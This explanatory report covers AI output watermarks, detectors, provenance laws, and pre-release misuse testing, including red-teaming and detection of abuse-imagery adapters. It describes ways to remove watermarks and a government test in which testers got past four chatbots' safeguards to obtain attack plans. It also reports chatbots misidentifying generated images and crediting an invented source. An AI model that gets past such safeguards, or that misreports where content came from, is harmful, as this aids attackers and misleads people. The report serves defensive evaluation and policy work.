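Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a simple method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each word, software uses the key and the previous word to select part of the vocabulary, and makes the words in that part slightly more likely. The favoured part changes at every step, so no word becomes noticeably common. (Real systems work with word fragments, but whole words are easier to follow.)

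Someone who writes without the key uses favoured words only as often as chance predicts. If the favoured part is a share γ of the vocabulary, and a text of *T* words contains *g* favoured ones, the detector computes

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of favoured words beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is how much that number typically varies by chance. If a 200-word text has 130 favoured words and γ = 0.5, chance would produce about 100, give or take 7, so the score is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

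Watermarks are much harder to detect in short texts. If 65 percent of the words are again favoured, a 20-word text has 13 favoured words and scores only 1.3. About 13 percent of unmarked texts of that length would have at least 13. To score 4, the text would need 19 favoured words out of 20. At a constant 65 percent, a text of *T* words scores 0.3√*T*, so the score reaches 4 at about 178 words.

Predictable text causes the same problem. Suppose half of the 200 words are names, quotations and set phrases that the model can't vary. Those 100 words include about 50 favoured ones by chance, and the other 100 include 65, for a total of 115 and a score of 2.1. A text like this would have to be four times as long to score as high as one where the model could choose every word freely.

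The threshold matters a lot when someone checks many texts. A university that tested 100,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 2,300 at a threshold of 2 and about three at a threshold of 4. But the higher threshold would miss more watermarked texts that are short or edited. These figures are accurate only if each word is separate evidence, so a careful detector counts a repeated phrase only once.

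### Watermarks at Google and Anthropic

Making some words more likely distorts the text a little. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this on average by changing only how words are randomly chosen from the model's probabilities. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidates for the next word according to its usual probabilities. The software uses the key and the preceding words to assign a 0 or a 1 to every word in the vocabulary. It then keeps the candidate with the 1, or picks at random if they tie.

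If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the two draws produce different words half the time, which raises the chance that the chosen word has a 1 from 50 to 62.5 percent. The assignments change with the context, so neither word becomes more common overall. If only one word fits, both draws produce it and the choice adds nothing to the watermark. Google's full system uses several rounds, which strengthens the signal.

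Google was already watermarking Gemini's text when Anthropic announced a version of the same technique for Claude in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It reports that in Google's tests, users gave watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at about the same rates, and raters who compared the two side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic also found no loss of quality in its internal tests.

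Anthropic first added the watermark to new models and had extended it to older ones, including Claude Opus 3, by early December. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark may be unreliable on some older models if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. The watermark identifies Claude but not the user. Files such as PNG and JPEG images get a C2PA record instead.

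Code usually carries a weaker mark than prose, because changing a term can break the program. Text that Claude only proofreads may carry almost no mark, because Claude chooses few of the words. If it chose only 20 of the 200 words in the earlier example, the expected score would be about 0.4. A translation carries the full mark, since Claude chooses every word. Light editing of marked text probably leaves some of the mark, while a complete rewrite removes it.

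### Objections to marking text

Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that a writing tool should never sacrifice any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues. Google's tests provide little evidence that watermarking lowers quality. An unmarked model also chooses at random between words such as "overcast" and "grey", so the watermark replaces one arbitrary choice with another. Gruber could still object to the purpose of the choice, but a writer who wants every word chosen on its merits would also have reason to object to the unmarked model.

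False accusations are a more serious concern. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, expects people to use the mark against anyone who used AI, even for reasonable help with editing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that a person drafted and Claude only tidied or translated. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

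Based on this arithmetic, Masnick's concern seems to apply more to some users than to others. Someone who asks Claude to fix commas faces little risk, but someone who writes in Turkish and has Claude translate the result into English could appear to have written nothing. Restricted access to the detector makes this worse. In early December, Anthropic offered it only to selected businesses and eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and educational institutions. A university might therefore be able to run a test that an accused student could not repeat.

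Masnick also notes that the European code of practice behind the watermark does not ask companies to mark text that a model only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked. Anthropic marks this text anyway, and does so worldwide. It says it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. Masnick doubts this explanation, but accepts that separating generated text from edited text would be complicated.

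Watermarks help only modestly against misuse. A watermark could have shown an editor that AI helped write the articles that Iranian users placed under invented names, but the same mark would appear on the work of honest freelancers who use AI to write in a second language.

### Marks in pictures, video and speech

Developers can add a watermark to a finished picture or build it in during generation. To watermark a finished picture, they train one neural network to encode the watermark as small changes to the picture and another to read it. They simulate cropping and compression during training so that the watermark can still be read after such edits. In a diffusion model, they can hide a pattern in the noise from which the picture starts, then check for it by estimating that noise from the finished picture. They can also fine-tune the last stage of the generator so that every picture it produces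 carries the watermark.

Developers use similar methods on video frames. Compression removes fine detail, but the detector can combine weak evidence from many frames. For speech, developers can add the mark to the finished audio or to the model's internal calculations as it generates the audio.

Watermarks survive ordinary handling much better than deliberate attempts to remove them. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) reports an attack that lowered the detection rate of even the most robust image watermark tested to 43 percent. The winners of a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024 removed 95.7 percent of the watermarks with hardly any visible damage. Both results concern schemes available to researchers, and a company's private scheme could do better or worse.

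Speech watermarks have a similar weakness. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, put known patterns into speech and tracked what remained after several other AI models regenerated the recordings, as some noise-removal tools do. Noise-removal models preserved gradual changes over time better than patterns confined to a small range of frequencies, but results varied between models, and no kind of pattern reliably survived all of them.

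Liu and colleagues therefore spread the mark over several stages of generation. They read it with two detectors, one for the raw sound wave and one for its frequencies, and choose the more reliable reading for each bit. This recovered the mark with 87.6 percent average accuracy after reconstruction. The mark can identify a user despite some errors, because a damaged code is usually much closer to the right user's code than to anyone else's. The system could pick out the source from up to 10,000 candidates. It was designed for a hosted service, where the attacker has the recording but no access to the model.

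### Why open models are the weak point

Most marks on an open model's outputs, like its filters, are optional for whoever runs it. FLUX.2 [dev] adds its watermark in a separate step. A text watermark depends on the software that picks each word, and users of open text models choose that software themselves.

A watermark built into a model's weights is harder to avoid than one added to the output afterward, because the model produces it without an extra step. But fine-tuning can weaken it, even when the user only wants to teach the model a new style. A signed provenance record offers no more protection, since nobody can force a private user to sign a file.

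Many businesses and casual users will leave the marking on, but a fraudster can choose a model that doesn't mark its output. As more good open models appear, a missing mark therefore becomes weaker evidence that content wasn't AI-generated.

### Detectors that work without a key

Fraud investigators and journalists often have to examine files that carry no mark. Detectors can help, but their false alarms can discredit genuine evidence. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five leading tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Overall, the tools labeled authentic images as AI-generated 13.33 percent of the time, and one did so 40 percent of the time.

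When fakes are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags, as can happen when screening chatbot requests for abuse. If one in ten pictures a newsroom checks is AI-generated, more than half of an average tool's flags would be wrong, even if it caught every fake. A politician caught on camera could also cite a mistaken flag as proof that a real picture is fake.

Text detectors such as Pangram look for habits of style, such as phrases that models overuse. They can examine text from models whose companies use no watermark. However, a person's writing can show the same habits, while it would match a watermark's secret key only by chance.

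### Chatbots that don't recognise fakes

Many people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. The Brennan Center for Justice tested whether generators would make fake election images, then showed the results to chatbots and asked about them. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots were "uniformly bad" at recognising the fakes. They often called generated pictures real, even ones they had made. Some linked the pictures to real events or credited invented scenes to real photographers.

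The researchers tried again after California's law on hidden disclosures took effect in August. In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, Ahmed (2026) reports that most chatbots weren't checking for the labels the law requires. Norden named Gemini as the exception. It read the metadata, did better than before, and advised users to look for other evidence too.

NewsGuard found much the same with videos from OpenAI's Sora. When the visible watermark was missing, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 78 to 95 percent of cases, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026). The Decoder reported that with the watermark in place, Grok failed 30 percent of the time, ChatGPT 7.5 percent and Gemini never. Grok attributed one marked video to "Sora News", an organisation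 that does not exist.

NewsGuard removed the visible watermark from five pictures made by Google's own generator, Nano Banana Pro. Gemini still recognised all five, probably because Google's hidden watermark was still there.

These failures are weak evidence about how durable watermarks are, because a chatbot usually judges a picture by what it shows. It can't find a hidden mark or read a file's metadata unless its developer has connected the right software. OpenAI could fairly easily make ChatGPT check for OpenAI's own marks, but recognising other companies' pictures would require shared standards or access to their detectors.

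### What the law requires now

The European Union, California and China all require some marking of generated content, but they cover different media.

| Place | In force since | Media | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones | Audio, images, video and text | Providers must mark outputs so that software can recognise them |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Images, video and audio | Large providers must include a hidden disclosure and offer a free detector |
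| China | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Providers must add visible labels in many cases and a hidden label in the metadata |

The European duty comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act. A July amendment set the two dates, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains, and since 2 December the duty has applied to older systems as well. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate rule requires clear labels on deepfakes and on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

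The voluntary code of practice helps companies meet these duties. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports around 190 signatories by the end of July. The code asks providers for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC, which develops technical standards for the news industry, notes that only C2PA currently meets the metadata requirements. Using both makes sense because a screenshot removes the metadata but may leave the watermark, while the metadata can carry details that don't fit in a watermark.

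Providers can also keep fingerprints or logs of their outputs and check later material against them. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which describes an earlier draft of the code, presents this as a fallback where other marks are unreliable, as with text. A log could identify a 20-word message that is too short for a watermark, but the company would have to keep records of what its users generated. Under the draft, providers were also expected to put compatible marks in each part of a mixed output. This would help with scams like the one that put new sound over real video of Anthony Albanese, because only the sound would carry a mark.

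California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. It does not cover text, so it would not have required Anthropic to watermark Claude's writing. Norden points out that one company's tool need not be able to read another company's hidden disclosure, so someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try several detectors.

Those detectors are often missing or poor. In Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, the news site and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked thirteen companies. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and among the others, only one company's tool recognised every test image from its own generator. An earlier audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that Meta did not seem to attach C2PA records to pictures and videos from its own AI service,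 although Meta helps run the coalition behind the standard.

China's rules give platforms more responsibility. A social network must check uploaded files for the hidden metadata and label the content if it finds any. It must also warn viewers about material it suspects is generated, even when the metadata is missing. Users may ask a provider for a version without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The rules also forbid anyone from maliciously removing or forging labels.

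Open models remain the hardest case for all three systems. The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its other duties, but not from the duty to mark outputs. California requires providers to withdraw the licence of a business that disables the hidden disclosure. A 2025 amendment also bars hosting sites from knowingly offering generators that lack this disclosure, starting in January 2027. That could make unmarked models harder for casual users to find, but it won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

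## Testing a model's misuse potential before release

Because developers can't recall published weights, they need to look for problems before release. A pre-release test should show what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how much it adds to the tools people already have. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, treats these tests as a basis for setting release conditions and designing safeguards.

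Each question needs its own test, since a chatbot that refuses every dangerous request may still contain dangerous knowledge, and a very capable model may pose little marginal risk.

### Marginal risk in six steps

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) A laboratory could apply their six steps to an open speech model that copies voices:

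1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. Here, a fraudster phones parents in their child's voice and asks for money.
2. Estimate the risk without the model. Impostors made such calls before voice cloning existed, and other free models can already copy voices.
3. List the existing defences. The parents can hang up and call their child, and a bank may question a large transfer.
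4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk. It might work well in a language that earlier models handled badly.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. Banks can stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but families are harder to reach.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Nobody knows how many fraudulent calls use a cloned voice, so any estimate of the increase is rough.

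Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier research and concluded that that research was insufficient to establish how much risk open models added. Child abuse imagery was a clearer case. Kale and colleagues, citing Kapoor and colleagues, call its marginal risk immediate and quantifiable.

The framework keeps people from blaming a model for harm that would happen anyway, but its result depends on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues' warning about accumulating risk applies here. If ten successive models each raise fraud by 5 percent over the one before, fraud ends up 63 percent higher. A developer could partly correct for this by also comparing the new model with the tools available on a fixed earlier date.

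A comparison of abilities can also miss a change in who gets hurt. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, cites a study of sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan. In that study, 55.8 percent of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. A new generator can therefore do more harm without producing better pictures if it makes a classmate easier to target. That increase is nearly impossible to measure in a controlled trial because making the pictures is often a crime.

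### The US guidelines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds its voluntary misuse guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, around marginal risk. The latest version is the second public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and NIST responded partly by making the guidelines more useful to developers of open models.

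The draft sets seven objectives. Developers should identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor what happens afterwards, and disclose how they did all this.

Assessment starts before training, when developers predict what the model will be able to do based on similar models already in use. For each likely attacker, they list the chain of tasks that leads to harm and mark where the model would help. Then they estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, compared with what the attacker could do using other tools.

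Once a model exists, NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive, precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. It also recommends red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past the safeguards. The specialists should have a clear goal, a reason to succeed and at least as much information as a real attacker. If they have less time or skill than an attacker, the developer should make their task easier. Because people keep finding new uses for a model after its release, the draft also advises leaving a margin of safety above the estimated risk.

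Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked for five changes, starting with risk thresholds. Without a threshold, two companies could measure the same risk and make opposite decisions while both following the guidelines.

The draft is also limited to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights. FLUX.2 [dev] is large enough, with 32 billion. Pocket TTS can copy anyone's voice, but its 100 million weights put it far below the threshold. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that people can misuse many smaller, specialised models too.

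### Trials with novices

A text model can do well on a biology exam without being much help to someone with no laboratory experience. To measure the help directly, researchers randomly divide novices into two groups. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may also use a language model. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their results is probably due to the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial published in 2026, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. They attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the group with language models, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the group with only the internet.

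The model group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture (growing living cells), 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, though chance could explain the difference. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

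So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on completion. The trial is better evidence that laboratory work was still a serious obstacle for novices in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. This is a general problem with such trials, because they take months and developers release new models in the meantime.

These trials measure how much a model helps an attacker, but a developer also needs to know whether safeguards would block that help. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the testers triggered safeguards on all four but got past them with common techniques. Within 12 hours on each platform, they had plans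 for a physical attack that GAO judged workable. This is strong evidence that the safeguards can be bypassed, but it is weak evidence about marginal risk because GAO did not report a comparison group that used only a search engine.

### Refusing a request and being unable to fulfil it

Testers of image and video generators usually send a fixed set of forbidden requests and count how many produce forbidden content. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 services that swap faces in pictures. When the auditors asked for swaps into nude images, 70 percent of the services complied and 30 percent refused because of some safeguard. SafeGen-Bench, a test for video generators, pairs written requests with pictures. The request and the picture are each harmless alone but likely to produce a harmful video together.

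A generator with a perfect test score may still allow a lot of misuse. Suppose it produces nothing forbidden in response to 300 forbidden requests. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of achieving this result, so the test can barely rule that rate out. At that rate, a million forbidden requests would yield 10,000 forbidden images. Real users also reword requests after a refusal, which a fixed set of test requests does not imitate.

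A generator that produces few forbidden pictures in testing may be refusing the requests or may lack the ability. The difference matters most for open models, because users can remove their filters. Testers can distinguish the two by switching off the filters and adding harmless versions of the same requests, as Leng and colleagues did. A model that then draws the harmless pictures well but not the forbidden ones probably lacks the ability.

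Such tests have long been scarcer for images, video and sound than for text. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023 and found that most covered only text, with little or nothing for audio and video. SafeGen-Bench suggests that researchers have begun to fill the gap. Testing each medium separately is also not enough. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, real footage of a routine military exercise and a fictional radio report of an invasion are each harmless, but together they could start a panic.

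### Testing after fine-tuning

Kale and colleagues note that offenders fine-tune image generators on their own computers with software that requires no programming. Testing only the original model therefore misses the versions that the most determined users will run. For the same reason, NIST tells evaluators to fine-tune the model when that would bring out more of its abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

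A fine-tuning test is most useful when the developer reports how many examples, how much computing and how much skill it took to restore the unwanted ability. Reporting only that a model "passed" or "failed" would hide how much more fine-tuning O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text models withstood than Maiwald and colleagues' protein models did. A model that withstands a given amount of fine-tuning may also fail at ten times that amount.

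Developers should also test the model together with the tools people are likely to add. Mai and colleagues cite research in which asking a model to edit part of a picture brought back nudity that unlearning had apparently removed. Adapters for a person's face need the same testing.

### When the test itself would be a crime

In the United States, intentionally generating child abuse imagery is illegal even for a safety test, so a developer cannot legally check whether a model can produce it by prompting the model to do so. The table is based on work by Kale and colleagues, who mainly describe US law.

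| | General public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May hold abuse imagery | No | Only in rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| May use digital fingerprints of it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May train a model on it | No | Only in rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| May generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the police are allowed to run the whole test, and they may lack the money or technical skill. Hotlines can give other organisations limited, secure access to real images to build detectors, but they cannot test what a generator produces.

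These rules prevent nearly every ordinary method of testing. Developers can't send a model forbidden requests or fine-tune it on abuse imagery to find out how quickly it learns, and researchers can't share a standard collection of test images. Even where the law permits the work, looking at the results can traumatise the people who do it. Kale and colleagues report that some developers test substitutes and others avoid the subject entirely, so a company may release an image generator without knowing whether it can produce such imagery.

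### Judging an adapter without generating anything

Websites that host models face the same problem with every adapter that users upload. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution called Gaussian probing, which estimates, without generating any images, whether an adapter was trained on abuse imagery.

The researchers attach the adapter to its base model, a diffusion model, feed in random noise with no written request, and record the numbers in some of the model's internal layers at each step. They stop before the model converts its final numbers into a picture. If *H*ₜ(*ν*ⱼ) stands for the internal numbers at step *t* for noise sample *ν*ⱼ, the adapter's signature is the average over *T* steps and *m* samples:

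Φ = (1/*mT*) Σⱼ Σₜ *H*ₜ(*ν*ⱼ)

A simple classifier then learns which signatures are typical of ordinary adapters, adapters for adult sexual content and adapters for child abuse imagery. The researchers chose purely random noise as the input partly for legal reasons, because inputs tuned to improve the classifier might also draw out abuse imagery, which a court could see as an attempt to generate it.

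The researchers first trained 1,000 ordinary adapters and 1,000 adult ones, varying the settings so that the classifier couldn't rely on how people usually train each kind. With two of the three base models, the signatures hardly distinguished one ordinary dataset from another but clearly separated ordinary from adult material. This suggests the method mostly responds to what the pictures show.

For the real test, the researchers used about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai, along with abuse adapters held by authorised organisations. The method caught every abuse adapter. The fourth column gives the lowest true detection rate that would produce this result at least 5 percent of the time.

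| Base model | Abuse adapters | Caught | Lowest plausible detection rate | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All | 85% | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | All | 92% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | All | 96% | 4.2% |

These limits assume that the adapters are independent and resemble the ones a website will receive. Outsiders can't check whether this is true because Suriyakumar and colleagues, for good reason, kept the origin of the abuse adapters secret. They present the results as evidence that the types can be told apart and don't promise near-perfect detection in practice.

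False alarms would still burden moderators. Suppose a website receives 100,000 adapters in a month, 100 of them made to generate child abuse imagery. Even if the method caught all 100, it would also wrongly flag about 1,000 others at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, or about 4,200 at a rate of 4.2 percent. Moderators could not lawfully check the flagged adapters by generating images, so they would have to look at the description and sample images or refer the file to the authorities. Some apparent false alarms may be correct. The method flagged roughly 2 to 4 percent of the adult adapters, and the researchers suspect that people trained some of these partly on abuse imagery.

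Despite the false alarms, this would improve on current practice. Civitai relies on users and outside organisations to report harmful models, so people can download them first. But the method covers only adapters trained directly on abuse imagery. It does not detect harmful combinations of harmless adapters or assess a new base model, and it has not been shown to recognise adapters for a particular victim. The method withstood the only kind of evasion the researchers tried, and they ask anyone who finds another to tell them privately before publishing it.

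### Lawful stand-ins and authorised testers

Most researchers studying this problem have to use a substitute for the real material, as Creţu and colleagues did with children in glasses. Others use adult nudity in place of child abuse, or consenting adults in place of deepfake victims. Mai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over, because a model may represent the real material differently and offenders may train their adapters in other ways. NIST advises that a substitute task should be at least as easy as the real one, so that a model's failure at the substitute gives some reassurance that it would also fail at the real task.

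Testing on adult material as a stand-in for abuse material can mislead. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared probing with a simpler method that classifies the adapter's weights directly. The two methods were about equally good at separating ordinary from adult adapters, so a team that tested only those might have chosen either. On abuse adapters, the simpler method was much worse than probing, with an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It probably did worse because it had so few abuse adapters to learn from, but a hosting website would have the same problem.

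Section 111 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise organisations to test directly whether an AI system can produce child abuse imagery or non-consensual intimate imagery. Mai and colleagues report that the scheme was not yet operating in November 2026. The United States has no equivalent. Authorised testers could check which substitutes for direct testing give reliable answers, and their findings would also help the many researchers who never get authorisation.

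### Legal terms with no agreed test

The same British act makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute an image generator intended for child abuse imagery, and it has a similar offence for adult intimate imagery. Several US states have their own laws, which define unlawful tools in different ways, and each definition is hard to turn into a technical test.

| Law | What makes a tool unlawful | What is hard to establish |
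|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2026 | Someone made it with the intention of producing abuse imagery | Intent, if a seized computer holds a model but no requests or pictures |
| Texas, 2025 | Producing abuse imagery is its sole intended purpose | The purpose of a tool that can also make lawful pictures |
| Tennessee | Someone designed it to produce abuse imagery | Whether the specialisation was deliberate |
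| Minnesota | It lets users undress identifiable people without much technical skill | Where photo editing ends and undressing begins |

Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions that could clarify the British law or its American counterparts. Gaussian probing could provide evidence that an adapter is specialised, but a court would still need to decide why someone made it. Vinith Suriyakumar co-invented Gaussian probing and also co-wrote the legal analysis, so that paper is not an independent endorsement of the method.

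Several other terms are unsettled. The law on intimate imagery protects identifiable people, but no guidance specifies how closely a generated face must resemble someone. British and American guidance also treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, but it is unclear whether a model's weights count as such data. One study recovered only 109 near copies after trying 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images, so this kind of conversion seems rare for large models. It may be more common for adapters trained on a handful of pictures.

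Investigators might also use membership inference to show that someone trained a model on a known abuse image. This too works better on small adapters than on large models, but a criminal court would need a much lower rate of false alarms than current methods consistently achieve.

### What developers can measure for each type of data

For speech, listening studies and similarity scores measure how good a copy is. The best-developed tests for time series concern privacy. The table lists the main methods for each type of data.

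| Type of data | What developers can measure | Method | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | How much the model helps a novice | Randomised trial with and without the model | Skilled attackers, and models released since the trial |
| Text | Whether safeguards hold | Red-teaming | Whether the attacker could have found the answer elsewhere |
| Images | Whether the model refuses or lacks the ability | Forbidden requests with filters on and off, then after fine-tuning | Rewording, and adapters that nobody has made yet |
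| Video | The same, including requests that start from a picture | Combined sets of text and images | Live deepfakes, and harm that comes from added sound |
| Speech | How closely a copy resembles the speaker | Similarity scores and listening studies | Whether the speaker consented, and whether a frightened relative would believe the call |
| Biological sequences | How well the model handles sequences its developer removed | Prediction tests before and after fine-tuning | Whether a laboratory could make a molecule that works |
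| Time series | Whether the model reveals whose data trained it | Membership inference | Forged readings, which can look the same as honest simulations |
| Image adapters | Whether someone trained the adapter on child abuse imagery | Internal responses to random noise | Combinations of adapters, new base models and particular victims |
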